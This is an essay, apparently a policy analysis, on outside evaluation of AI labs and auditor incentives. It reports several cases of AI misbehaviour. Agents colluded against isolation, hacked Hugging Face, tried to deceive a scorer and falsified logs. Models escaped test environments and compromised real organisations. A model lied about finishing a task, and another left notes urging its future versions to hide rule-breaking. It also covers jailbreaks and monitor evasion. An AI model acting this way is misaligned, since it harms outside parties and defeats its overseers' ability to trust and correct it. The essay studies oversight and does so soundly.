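The best recent evidence that outsiders add something comes from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and read agents' reasoning in its original form.

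As usual, METR took no fee but used the lab's models for free, in this case about $400,000 worth. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others.

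OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 July, said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, and more than two days before the main attack, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the flag and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first evening.

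OpenAI's August account is less clear. In the post's summary, OpenAI calls agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but it later says that most agents already had the right flag and often kept attacking because they were worried about the scorer. In its full technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. So OpenAI and METR agree on most of the facts and differ in emphasis.

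If agents steal answers, a lab can hide the answers better, but if they try to deceive whatever is grading them, the lab has to worry about every automated check it relies on, including those meant to show that a model is safe. Some of these agents also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, and METR found such falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports, reassuringly, that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

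It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have worked out alone. Its own investigation was still under way, and it acknowledges that the outsiders' work informed its report. METR's effect on the evidence is clearer. The outside investigators had planned to stay two days and at first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When a lab investigates itself, no outsider is there to point out such gaps.

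The investigation had serious weaknesses, most of which METR itself describes. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. The investigators also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR says, as it did in its earlier risk report, that concern for its relations with labs influenced its drafting, since a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again.

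The investigation's biggest gap was that OpenAI and METR had agreed it would not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, or whether its planned fixes would work. Readers now have good reason to believe the account of what the agents did, but the investigation gives them no additional reason to believe that OpenAI has solved the problem.

### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

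Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public earlier in 2026, the UK's AISI tested whether the model's safeguards worked, but couldn't finish. Its experts looked for ways around the filters meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. After six hours of work, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. The Decoder reported that it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

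OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem, and nothing suggests that OpenAI refused access. OpenAI says its own campaigns with external testers confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

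That is slightly too harsh, since the external testers were not OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI ran those campaigns and reported the results, and blocking known jailbreaks is easier than blocking new ones. AISI's result shows that an earlier version was weak, and it probably made the product safer by giving OpenAI more reason to strengthen the filters. But outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account to judge how good the released filters were, as they would have if AISI had never tested the model.

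Outside testers found other unflattering results on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Publishing the result counts in OpenAI's favour, and a reader can believe a result like this without much further checking.

### Irregular and the competence of outsiders

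The evidence against outsiders comes mainly from one firm, Irregular, which ran exercises where models attacked a simulated target. Irregular meant to keep the exercises off the internet but misconfigured the environment. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got online during the tests and compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

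In the OpenAI case, Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, and the made-up name of a target happened to match a real web address. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident involving one of its models. In Anthropic's cases, Freedman and Hadfield say, the models stole data from one company and planted malware at another.

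It is unclear whether Google was also affected. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website names Google as a customer. But Irregular would not go into details when asked whether any clients besides the three known companies were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The firm later published findings from its own investigation. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that they contained nothing new and did not give the total number of incidents.

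AISI also had an accident, in a test that began on 25 July. It deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not specify how they were allowed to use it. AISI counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model or models from another lab. Its monitoring caught the activity after three days, whereas Anthropic's incidents in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months. AISI staff contained the activity within about an hour, and AISI then told OpenAI and published an account.

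These accidents weaken the assumption that a firm is competent because it is independent and specialised. They don't show that labs are better at isolating tests, since OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment and did more damage. A badly isolated test also doesn't prove that the tester's conclusions are wrong, as Irregular may be good at judging how well a model hacks but poor at containing it. Poor containment can still distort the results, though, because a model that unexpectedly has internet access might find help there, and its score would then overstate what it can do alone.

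The Irregular case also shows a risk that is smaller when labs test themselves. Three competing labs used the same firm, so its mistake affected all of them. If a handful of verifiers end up testing the whole industry, which is likely while the field is so small, their errors will also be shared across labs. A firm could miss the same danger at several labs just as it could repeat a faulty setup, so its favourable reports on those labs are weaker evidence than they seem.

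Some of outsiders' errors come from the limits of evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that accuracy falls as the systems become more complex. Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo found at least moderate signs of this in 22 per cent of GPT-5.5 samples, up from 17 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4. A lab's own testers face the same difficulty, which lowers confidence in everybody's results and means that hiring an outsider can't bring *b* anywhere near zero.

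Irregular's account of itself has the same weaknesses as a lab's. The firm knows more than anyone about what went wrong, it needs its clients' confidence, outsiders can't inspect its records, and no independent body appears to have published a check of them. If the supervisory body that Brundage and colleagues want already existed, Irregular would not be the only one deciding whether to disclose the number of incidents in its tests.

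## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator with good incentives is willing to report a problem, but it also needs to see the evidence and have the right to publish its findings. In the earlier example of 1,000 safety claims, the capable reviewer passed 800 and failed 200, and 160 of those 200 were false. If the lab can block any report it dislikes, the 800 passes are as reliable as before, but the 200 failures go unpublished, and the public can't tell those claims from ones nobody has reviewed. People will still give each of them an 80 per cent chance of being true, although anyone who had read the reports would give it 20 per cent.

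A veto over publication does more harm if the lab can hire several reviewers and publish only the most favourable report. With three capable reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, almost half of false claims would get at least one pass. A published pass would then raise belief in the claim only to 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a single reviewer whose report is always published.

### What each level of access can test

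| What the evaluator can see | Claims it can test | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | The filters on the released product block dangerous requests | What the model can do without filters; systems the lab uses only internally |
| Unreleased models, with safeguards on or lowered | The model lacks a dangerous ability, as opposed to having one behind a filter | Whether customers will get the same version |
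| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training data and logs | Training did not reward deception; the lab did not train the model on the test questions | What managers knew and why they made their choices |
| Internal documents and messages | The lab follows its own policy; somebody acted on warnings | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Private interviews with staff | The official account matches what employees saw | Anything employees don't know or are afraid to say |

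OpenAI has let outside testers try early checkpoints of unreleased models since GPT-4. For some tests of hacking ability, it also lowers the model's safeguards, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to attack a computer if it refuses to try. A hidden ability matters because someone who stole the weights or found a jailbreak could use it.

El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* reports that outsiders have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release, which leaves too little time to find misaligned behaviour or to look at how the lab uses the model internally. Some of that behaviour appears during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking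 from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never have found those notes.

Evaluators can find a lab's documents useful even without new access to a model. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of what METR saw: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews side by side, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how much its opinion changed after further contact with Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as well.

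METR had several levels of access for its later study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had estimated in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it could include unreleased models.

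The two estimates are close, given how wide the interval is. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The results for the newer, unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

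METR's access also helped it discount dramatic evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If someone had leaked the polls on their own, the public would probably have believed a much higher figure.

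### The tools and settings around a model

An evaluator with the right model can still test it in the wrong conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which answer a user's question. An agent instead runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, a memory, a way to break a task into steps and a budget of time or computing power. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarises the guidance as saying that what a model can do depends on this whole system, and compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, but the technical point doesn't depend on that position.

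The number of attempts an evaluator allows can by itself change a result greatly. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer in 20 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt per computer reports a success rate of 20 per cent. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts, the model fails at all ten only 11 per cent of the time, so the success rate is 89 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a real attacker will rarely stop after one try.

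An evaluator that wants to know how dangerous a model is needs the best tools available, which the lab may have built for its own use. The evaluator should also publish the tools, the number of attempts and the budget along with the score. A lab can misuse this guidance by blaming almost any unwelcome result on an unrealistic harness. That excuse is harder to make if the lab and evaluator agree on the settings before the test.

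### The Volkswagen problem

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The Volkswagen problem in AI is that a company could also behave differently when tested. A lab could supply a model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells, monitor more carefully during the evaluation, or train the model on questions like the evaluators'.

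Evaluators need a different kind of access to detect each trick. To catch a substituted model, they have to compare it with the one customers use. They would need logs from before their visit to tell whether monitoring had improved only while they were there, and training data to tell whether the model had been trained for the test.

An AI model may recognise a test even if everyone at the lab is honest, a difficulty that Volkswagen's inspectors did not face. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

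OpenAI warns that these results may be misleading if the models became better at noticing evaluations. The training may have made the models more honest, more alert to tests, or both, and the scores alone can't separate these effects. One check is to look at records of the models' ordinary work inside the lab, where they have less reason to suspect a test, but only the lab can supply those records.

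### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees would work inside the company, a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators. The six have company laptops, office space and internal tools "on a par" with those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

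Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their internal design) are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it. The six evaluators are also walled off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning against the raw evidence.

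METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the tiers as follows:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
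- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

The step from the first tier to the second matters most to readers because it removes the lab's veto. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Accounts differ on the categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legal advice and architecture. Infobae and Reuters report that METR may not see those three at all, which would leave the redaction categories unstated.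 The categories might then include training methods and computing power, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive and which an evaluator would often need to cite.

This arrangement is more open than the labs first wanted. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

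Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of 5 November on the pace of Anthropic's progress, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Infobae, METR admits that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded scheme and began well before it.

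The redactions especially affected METR's conclusion that it saw no sign of any major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's models improving over the next 12 months. This would be alarming if true, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as Mowshowitz notes. METR also said that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times and that it was not confident. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He still thought they were right, and said Anthropic was continuing to weigh the trade-off.

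An evaluator's right to comment on redactions lets it challenge unjustified ones. If Anthropic removed an embarrassing fact and called it a trade secret, METR could say so publicly. But if METR agrees that a secret is genuine, readers still can't see the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could read the full report and say whether it reached the same conclusion, which would at least protect readers from one team's mistakes.

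Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous bets before they harm the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He argues that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material.

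Krell's objection is about resources, and Anthropic and METR could address it with more staff. The difference in authority between METR and bank examiners is harder to fix. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners act for a government, so a bank can't decline their visit or choose which agency sends them.

### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot in summer 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed them. The article also reported that OpenAI could redact some findings from the public summary. On 16 November, OpenAI announced broader agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical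 documents, and may talk to researchers, but each gets only the access OpenAI considers necessary for that evaluator's assessment.

**Apollo Research** has the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will investigate subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will assess:

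1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim is directly relevant to the Volkswagen problem because it concerns what models did in real work. To test the claims, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and read records of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. UA.News reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but may not withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

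METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and reports from the monitoring system, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. In October METR had proposed that evaluators ideally get access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower in scope than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring.

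**Transluce** will search for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on a model after its main training. OpenAI approves in advance which models, safety documents and researchers Transluce can use. **Goodfire**, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying, will study models' internal workings during training to help OpenAI monitor and correct them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

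The rules on talking to employees are the most contentious. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An employee therefore can't warn Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

An *attestation rule* also covers what employees say. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement or establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

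The rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers can be mistaken about systems they don't run, and an anonymous remark is weak evidence. But it also gives OpenAI some control over whether bad news about it is published. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to attest to something about monitoring, but not what the engineer had said, so readers would have to guess whether the matter was serious.

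Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

If Apollo believes a passage is merely embarrassing and OpenAI calls it a secret, a dispute-resolution clause could send the passage to a neutral expert who has signed the same confidentiality agreement. A cooling-off period, which bars evaluators from joining the lab or its rivals for some time after an evaluation, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer and the risk that evaluators take secrets with them. Journalists covering the two schemes have written little about either term, though both would affect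 how much a reader should trust the evaluators' reports.

| | Anthropic's scheme: METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff in the top tier; others have less access | Six people from Apollo for four months; METR, Transluce and Goodfire on separate terms |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed topics; for Apollo, four claims about particular models and periods |
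| Internal tools | Roughly those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected for each assessment |
| Staff | May share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | For Apollo, people OpenAI approves |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and, as a rule, architecture | For Apollo, anything withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Use of what staff say | No attestation rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
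| Lab's power over publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
| Evaluator's reply to redactions | May say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

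OpenAI's history supports her point about messages, since staff had noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider could learn what the agents did from the training logs, but staff messages would be the more obvious place to learn who knew and what they did next.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms it cites come from the companies' own announcements.

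OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo itself has said it needs employee-level access, but calls the pilot an ambitious first step, according to El Observador.

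Apollo has four months to answer four precise questions. This narrow scope will let readers tell whether Apollo answered them, whereas a team free to look at everything may produce a vaguer report. But the agreement may leave out a lab's most serious problem because nobody thought to include it. The critics are right that the pilot gives Apollo much less access than an employee has.

### Three dismissals

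Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, had published a story about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named the suspected leaker as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

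All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak had been on the OpenAI team that worked with METR and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

The researchers report that OpenAI gave them different reasons. According to Korbak's account in the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, but that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had read an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given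 her access for recruiting and ignored her requests to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that the company fired no one for raising safety concerns. Korbak and Balesni had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not approved for this, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so its objection in her case is unclear.

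Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. OpenAI's denial could be true, but Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong reasons not to admit it, so the denial should carry little weight with OpenAI's remaining staff.

The effect on evaluators depends more on what employees believe happened than on what actually happened. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is hardly neutral, but it would be surprising if they weren't more cautious after OpenAI fired a member of its own METR team over, by his account, how he had talked to METR. He wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors. Anthropic's published rule goes some way towards this by specifying which subjects staff should avoid.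 With only a list of approved interviewees, employees would know who may speak but not what they can safely say.

The dispute also shows why the ban on sharing architecture matters. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. The researchers had argued that some new designs would let models reason more without writing it down. In Astra, information from a later layer of the model passes back to an earlier one, which allows more computation between written words. OpenAI reports in its system card that monitors are substantially less able to follow Astra's reasoning.

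Outside evaluators can measure how well a model reasons without writing anything down, even if they can't see its design. In one outside test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. But OpenAI had already built the model by then. Evaluators who could see planned designs might warn, while the lab could still change them, that the next model would be harder to monitor.

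### Access that a lab can withdraw

All these arrangements depend on the lab's consent, so a sceptic can argue that the lab could withdraw access whenever it likes. Neither scheme appears to have produced a public report by early December 2026, so no one has yet seen how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond to a damaging one.

The record since March 2023 is better than the objection suggests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a dozen evaluations from that period in which a company took part, though no company had to keep inviting METR back. But METR cannot examine an unreleased model if the lab refuses.

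The threat of losing access can influence evaluators even if no one carries it out. METR has admitted that wanting to preserve good relations affected what it wrote, so it may have kept its access for years partly because it was tactful. Access can also shrink without ending, as it did between Altman's promise in September and the November terms.

If a lab withdrew an evaluator's access, that would at least be informative if the public heard about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 labs in 100 have a serious problem to hide and half of them would expel an evaluator early, while one in ten of the other 80 would do so for an innocent reason, such as cost. Ten labs with a problem and eight without one would then expel their evaluators, so news of an expulsion should raise the probability of a problem from 20 to 56 per cent. A lab that expected people to reason this way would be more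 reluctant to expel its evaluator. The deterrent is strongest if the evaluator may announce that its access has ended and publish what it had found by then.

A pilot with a fixed end date makes it easier for OpenAI to drop Apollo after a critical report. OpenAI would not have to expel Apollo, because it could let the four months run out and cite cost or changed priorities. A legal right of access would take that choice away from OpenAI. Without one, Apollo could ask OpenAI to commit to a second assessment before Apollo publishes the first.

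## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

A lab that can end an evaluator's access can often stop paying it too, and the White House accord does not stop signatories from choosing and paying their own auditors. Companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, rate their bonds and, in some places, measure their pollution, so there is a long record of how this client-pays model works.

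### The auditor's decision

Suppose an auditor discovers that a lab's safeguards are weaker than the lab claims. It can say so or write a lenient report, and leniency pays if

*dF* > *qC*

Here *F* is the income the auditor still expects from the lab, and *d* is the chance of losing it after an adverse report. The chance that someone exposes a lenient report is *q*, and *C* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost clients.

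The following figures are invented. Fees of $2 million a year for five years make *F* $10 million. If the lab would dismiss a critical auditor 60 per cent of the time, an honest report costs the auditor $6 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the auditor is better off financially being lenient. If the chance of exposure rises to 15 per cent, the expected penalty is $7.5 million and the auditor is better off being honest. The auditor is also better off being honest if the lab has no say in who audits it, because the chance of dismissal, *d*, is then zero.

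Bigger penalties are a less reliable fix. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $120 million, and a small auditor doesn't have that much to lose. If the whole firm is worth $20 million, even a 15 per cent chance of exposure costs it at most $3 million on average. Actual fines can be much smaller. Policy researcher Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. They may also have lost clients, but a fine of that size alone wouldn't deter the auditor in the example even if exposure were certain.

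### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began in 1996, many of its more polluting factories must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Factories, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit of a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 (roughly $480), so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

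Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different rules over two years. They studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 kept the old system, and the researchers randomly selected the other 233 for a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
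2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which readings it would cover.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

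Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it) and 7 per cent as above it. The colleges found 19 per cent just below and 59 per cent above.

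The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them than at those that had, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors moving to the new system. Max Bazerman and other researchers had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in Gujarat, at least, different rules were enough to make the same firms more truthful.

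Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

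Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would shop for lenient ones. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and take a bribe as well. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that two of the rules had effects of their own. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and under the old system auditors were more accurate if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients.

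The old system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. Gujarat licensed its auditors and made them requalify every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. False reports were common anyway. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so auditors had little reason to fear exposure. Licensing and rotation therefore achieve little if nobody checks the audits.

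### Mortgage ratings, Enron and Wirecard

Before 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The top grade, AAA, was supposed to mean that investors were very unlikely to lose money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crash, reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

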